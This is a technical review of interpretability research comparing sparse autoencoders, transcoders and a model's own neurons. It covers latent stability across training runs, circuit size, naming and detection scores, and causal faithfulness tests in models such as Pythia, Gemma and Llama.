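If an SAE finds the features a language model uses, a second training run should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one-to-one and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder directions did too.

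Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared between runs. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Additional runs produced matches for more latents, but slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Latents with counterparts in more runs were easier to describe on average, but many without counterparts were interpretable too. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given a description of this latent, a language model could predict when it fired with a score of 0.87, but the latent matched to it in the other run was almost unrelated.

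SAEs with an L1 penalty learned more of the same latents across runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with L1 SAEs had found over 90% of latents in both runs, though with smaller dictionaries. TopK's success on independent synthetic features therefore doesn't make it more dependable than L1 on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues came to a similar view after finding that handicapped TopK SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B.

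Two runs could disagree even if all their latents are true features, because a language model may have far more features than an SAE has latents, and each run could learn a different set. That would fit the evidence that many latents persist in larger SAEs. Longer training increased agreement, so stopping too early may also explain some of the differences. But larger dictionaries agreed less, and they should have agreed more if they were getting closer to a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activation space, not the complete list of features that the model uses. So if an SAE has no latent for a concept, an auditor has very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

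### Known and unknown concepts

In reply to the negative results, Peng and colleagues argue that an SAE has an advantage when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. In the probing and steering tests, by contrast, the researcher names a concept first and then tries to detect it or add it to a response. Labelled examples, prompts and fine-tuning all suit that task.

For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on news headlines. An SAE trained on headlines produces a long list of concepts, such as protest, economic inequality and direct requests to the reader, and the researcher can check which of them predict clicks. A concept may be ordinary and still count as "unknown" if the researcher didn't know it was relevant. Peng and colleagues propose similar uses in auditing, such as finding unsuspected concepts that bias a model's output.

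This use can tolerate flawed latents, as long as the researcher tests the resulting idea separately. A latent that fires on only half of all headlines about protest can still give a researcher the idea that protest attracts clicks, which the researcher can then test by labeling new headlines by hand. Correlation is a bigger risk, as it was with "December" and "Christmas". If headlines about protest usually mention the police, the researcher may give the label "protest" to a latent for the combination. The new data will then support the idea that protest attracts clicks, even if readers click because of the police.

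The distinction fits the pattern of successes and failures, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. In a test close to discovery, Kantamneni and colleagues read descriptions of the most predictive latents and found spurious patterns and wrong labels in their data sets that they hadn't specified in advance. Simple methods without an SAE gave similar results. Partly random SAEs also produce thousands of readable latents, so they would be a useful baseline for discovery too. If they suggested equally good hypotheses about headlines, the quality of the hypotheses would come from the language model's activations and the automatic descriptions, and hardly at all from the directions that the SAE had learned.

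## Are sparse features easier to inspect than the network's own neurons?

Besides a partly random dictionary, another baseline for a sparse autoencoder is the network's own neurons, which need no further training. Most interpretability researchers gave up on single neurons around 2023, but several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this was too hasty.

### The case for learned dictionaries

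In 2023, Bricken and colleagues argued that there are better units of analysis than neurons. They decomposed the 512 neurons of a small language model into more than 4,000 latents, and both human and automated ratings of interpretability were higher for the latents. Researchers had also seen polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated inputs, in image models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* mentions one that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

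In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that a sparse dictionary might recover features in superposition, since superposition only works when features are rarely active. Their interpretability ratings compared the dictionary's latents with directions found by other methods. Shabalin and Piotrowski note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) that later automated tests again scored learned features above neurons.

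The result of comparing sparse features with neurons depends on what counts as a neuron, and on whether the test includes the neuron's weak activations as well as its strong ones.

### Neurons and MLP outputs

An MLP layer first computes a long list of hidden activations $h$, applying a nonlinearity to each entry separately. It then multiplies the list by an output matrix:

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

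The entries of $h$ are neurons, but earlier work on circuits used the entries of $m$, which are not neurons, as the baseline for learned features, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

The neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. No nonlinearity acts separately on each entry of $m$, or of a word embedding, so a feature has no particular reason to line up with a single entry.

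Suppose only one neuron is active, with a value of 3, and its column in $W_{\text{down}}$ is $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The output is then $(1.5, -1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$, so it takes four non-zero numbers to describe the outputs but only one to describe the neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 outputs per layer, so a single active neuron can change thousands of outputs.

### Circuits made of neurons

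Arora and colleagues measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". They looked for a small circuit that preserves the difference between the two scores.

1. They used 300 pairs of sentences, which differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, to estimate how much each unit contributes to the difference.
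2. They kept the units with the largest contributions and fixed all the others at their average activations.
3. They tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

If $m_M$ is the score difference in the full model, $m_C$ the difference with only the circuit intact and $m_\varnothing$ the difference with every unit fixed at its average, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m_M - m_\varnothing}$$

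With values of 5, 4.6 and 1, this gives $3.6/4 = 0.9$. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit's units and leaves the others intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. They were somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents, but this remaining gap came from how the researchers had estimated contributions. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradients along the way. It needs many passes through the model and can be inaccurate in deep networks.

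Arora and colleagues instead used a method called RelP, which holds parts of the computation, such as the attention weights between tokens, fixed at their values for the current input. This makes the model linear around that input, so a single backward pass is enough to calculate each unit's contribution. The contribution is the change in the unit's activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and a gradient of 0.2, contributes (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4.

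With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers used the linear approximation only to help choose the neurons, and ran the final test on the original model. Neurons also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs when the researchers used single sentences instead of matched pairs.

This is strong evidence against the belief that circuits made of neurons must be large. It is weaker evidence about inspection, because the agreement test doesn't measure whether anyone can name the 200 neurons. The number of connections is also a problem. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

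In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to trace how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those in an earlier study of a different model. That study had traced the same kind of question using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers.

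Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. On most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These neurons pass the naming and intervention tests, at least on this type of question. But they make up less than a tenth of the circuit's neurons, and the researchers chose them for their readable descriptions.

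### Scores for naming and detection

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran the SAEBench tests on neurons, SAEs and transcoders. They also tested a thresholded version of the neurons, which keeps the ten most active for each token and sets the rest to zero. The table gives two of the scores for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The naming score comes from automatic descriptions, as in the tests of partly random SAEs, and the detection score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a few units.

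| Units | Naming, Gemma | Detection, Gemma | Naming, Llama | Detection, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | 0.854 | not tested | not tested |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.751 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.807 | 0.832 |
| Neurons of an untrained network | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.656 | 0.837 |

Thresholding almost closed the gap in naming but made detection worse, probably because weak activations carry information that a classifier can use, even though they are hard to describe. In Gemma-2-2B, the ten most active neurons explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. Thresholding therefore makes neurons about as easy to describe as latents, but it discards much of what the layer does.

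Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and SAEs are similarly interpretable, but the scores for the untrained network make this less clear. In Gemma-2-2B, training raised the neurons' naming score by only 0.031, from 0.679 to 0.710, while the SAE scored 0.103 above the untrained network. The untrained network also had almost no feature absorption (0.007, compared with 0.087 for the SAE), so the trained neurons' score of zero on that test isn't evidence that they represent concepts well.

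The human ratings were closer. One of the researchers judged 50 units of each kind by the ten texts that most strongly activated each unit, without knowing where the unit came from.

| Units | Surface pattern, such as one word | Broader concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

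Transcoder latents were readable about twice as often as ordinary neurons, mainly because more of them responded to surface patterns. SAE latents were readable no more often than neurons. A single annotator judged 50 units of each kind, so small differences mean little, but the share of SAE latents with no clear pattern, about 70%, is striking.

Neurons and latents could score similarly because they are the same features. To check, Ye and colleagues compared the direction each neuron adds to the layer's output with the decoder directions of a transcoder for Gemma-2-2B. Only 527 of the transcoder's 16,384 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a neuron, and for 66% of latents the similarity did not exceed 0.3 with any neuron. Of the neurons with a close match, 23 of 50 were readable, compared with 9 of 50 neurons without one. The transcoder therefore seems to have reproduced some of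 the more readable neurons.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied this overlap in 13 published transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. These models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's value is a product:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to the ReLU, so $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive. If $g = 3$, the neuron's value is about 9 when $u = 3$ and about −9 when $u = -3$. Large positive values come from inputs roughly along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and large negative values from inputs roughly along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

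They call a transcoder latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder direction closely matches the direction that activates one of these neurons and its decoder direction closely matches the direction that the same neuron writes. Both cosine similarities must be above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Random directions would almost never match this closely.

Neuron features are a minority of latents but fire far more often than the rest. With a cutoff of 0.6, in transcoders with 262,000 latents placed two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, they rose from 5.9% of latents in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. Their share of all activations rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. With a cutoff of 0.7, their share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, ranged from 14% to 59% and was above half in seven of the 13 transcoders. It was usually lower in the first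 half of the layers, where it ranged from 10% to 46%.

The copies aren't exact. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fired about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the texts where the neuron fired. In effect, the transcoder had often learned the neuron without many of its weaker activations, similar to what Ye and colleagues did by hand with a threshold.

### Do the other latents come back?

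Shabalin and Piotrowski tested stability by training pairs of TopK transcoders on the same layer with different random starting weights. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, including 7,600 neuron features. With a million latents, 22,000 had a match, including 10,500 neuron features. At both sizes, over 90% of the neuron features had a match, compared with only about 9% of the other latents in the smaller transcoder and 1% in the larger one.

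They found a possible cause in the training. The encoders of most neuron features had turned almost completely away from their random starting directions, but the encoders of the other latents still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions. Each run starts from different random directions, so latents that hardly move can't be expected to match between runs. These latents may be leftovers of the starting weights rather than features of the model.

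This explanation doesn't apply to JumpReLU transcoders, where most active latents moved far from their starting directions. In a transcoder with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 reappeared in a second run. The transcoder contained only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the stable latents must have been something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski write in their summary that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, which is too strong given this result. They acknowledge the other stable latents but don't try to explain them.

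A latent can also match a neuron because of how the encoder was initialized. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions, 92% of latents ended up with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% when the encoders started at random directions. Matches in transcoders that start from random directions are better evidence, because training produced them.

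### Which units reflect the model's computation?

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output accurately and still change the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this change by replacing MLP layers with sparse versions and comparing the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Keeping only the most active neurons gave poor results at first. After a linear map was trained for each layer to correct the output, these neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

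The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the linear maps were trained partly to reduce the KL divergence, while a standard transcoder only learns to imitate the layer's output. A transcoder with a similar correction might have done better.

The second test used the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each of the layer's inputs affects each output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that of the original layer. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05.

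Latents that copy single neurons account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer on small changes. This is partly expected, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, and a latent that copies a neuron reproduces one of those terms. But a latent that correctly combined several neurons should also have contributed. The test doesn't cover large changes, such as switching a feature off, which matter more for interventions.

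Shabalin and Piotrowski switched features off in an experiment on addition. Earlier researchers had traced two-number addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting these to zero lowered accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a published transcoder that write to the same part of the layer's output. They divided these latents into 63 that closely matched the decoder direction of one of the 28 neurons and 24 that matched less well.

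| Units removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 63 closely matching latents | 75.2% |
| 24 other latents | No noticeable change |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 other latents as artifacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing them along with the 63 main latents lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points. The 24 may act as a backup that matters only when the main latents are missing, in which case removing them alone would underestimate their role.

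### Where neurons do worse

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared classifiers that used a single neuron with classifiers that used a single SAE feature, on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used to test SAEs. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Neurons had the higher average AUC in all eight models, by between 0.011 and 0.071. The neurons weren't thresholded, so their weak activations could help.

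Those weak activations make neurons harder to interpret. In a separate test, a language model saw ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to match a new text to one of the two units. When all the texts came from the units' strongest activations, the model scored about as well on neurons as on transcoder latents. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, its scores fell noticeably more for neurons than for latents. A label based on a neuron's top examples may therefore be wrong for most of the texts that activate the neuron.

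The word "red" shows how a transcoder can help. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one of its layers become active. One also responds to "transparent", another to various colour words, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". None of them means "red" by itself. One latent in a TopK transcoder had only the word "red" among its strongest examples, and its decoder direction was close to a weighted sum of these three neurons and a fourth:

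$$0.49\,n_{\text{red/transparent}} + 0.40\,n_{\text{colour}} + 0.21\,n_{\text{red/ted}} + 0.18\,n_{\text{rid/rig}}$$

This sum had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the latent's direction, compared with 0.58 for the first neuron alone. Here the transcoder turned several polysemantic neurons into one readable feature, as expected from the original argument for dictionaries. In a different, published transcoder for the same layer, however, the latent for the first neuron had the same mixture of "red" and "transparent".

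Word pairs are an even clearer case. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", and searched the first six layers for the unit that best detected each pair. The negative examples contained only one word of the pair, so a unit that detected only "security" would fail. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit.

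| Model | Units | Strongest example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Published JumpReLU transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka TopK transcoder | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Neurons | 20.1% |

The neurons in Gemma 3 4B carry information about the pairs. A classifier using eight neurons had an AUC of at least 0.98 in each of the six layers, about as good as a classifier using one transcoder latent. But the information is spread over several neurons, so someone reading them one at a time won't see it.

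The advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained, since the plain TopK transcoder in the table was hardly better than neurons. Without any dictionary, the neurons in Gemma 4 26B did about as well as the Matryoshka transcoder. That model is a mixture of experts, which has many small MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. It therefore has many more neurons, and each can be more specialized.

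A latent for "social security" may also be a composed feature, like "red triangle", that the transcoder learned only because it makes the code sparser. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how much the model itself represents such features. The word-pair test shows that transcoders are better for finding specific phrases, but it doesn't show that the phrases are units in the model's computation.

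Learned features generally have more of an advantage over neurons in early layers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced circuits through transcoder latents, neuron features made up at least 40% of the latents in the last third of the layers for nearly every transcoder, but at most about a third in the early layers. This may be because early-layer neurons are more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

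### Correlated concepts, stability and cost

None of these studies isolates the effect of correlation, because they use ordinary text or fixed sentence templates and don't vary how often two concepts occur together. The word-pair test comes closest, because it includes each word without the other, but all its pairs often occur together. We can't tell from these results whether correlation harms neurons or learned features more.

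If a neuron responds to both "December" and "Christmas", the network itself has combined them, and someone who wants to explain the network needs to know that. A latent that responds to both may exist only because the sparse method combined two features that the network keeps apart. Using neurons avoids the hedging and absorption that dictionary training can add, but it still requires checking text that contains one concept without the other, because a neuron's top examples can mislead in the same way as a latent's.

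A trained model has only one set of neurons, so they are also perfectly stable in that limited sense. Retraining the model from different random weights could produce different neurons, but these comparisons don't test that. The comparisons also concern ordinary networks. Networks trained to be sparse, such as the Sparse Transformer by Korznikov and colleagues, can have more readable neurons from the start.

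Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a TopK transcoder for a single layer in about three hours on one H200, a high-end graphics processor. That is manageable for one layer of a small model, but the compute needed grows with the number of layers and the size of the model. Neurons need no such training, although the linear maps that improved their faithfulness had to be trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders with fewer than four latents per neuron in the layer, since narrower ones may mostly learn imperfect copies of the neurons.

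| Test | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | About as readable as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but less so over the full range | Higher automated scores; transcoders did better than SAEs in a small human test |
| Detection | Equal to or better than transcoders on 113 general tasks; single neurons rarely detect specific word pairs | Some transcoders detect word pairs well, but others hardly do better than neurons |
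| Causal faithfulness | About 200 neurons reproduce subject–verb agreement; with a linear correction, thresholded neurons preserve predictions better than transcoders | Transcoders reconstruct layer outputs better; most of their agreement with the layer's Jacobian comes from copies of neurons |
| Stability | Fixed once the model is trained | Copies of neurons usually come back in a second run; other latents rarely do in TopK transcoders, but many do in JumpReLU ones |
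| Cost | No dictionary to train, but circuits can contain hundreds of neurons | About three GPU-hours per layer for a TopK transcoder in these experiments |
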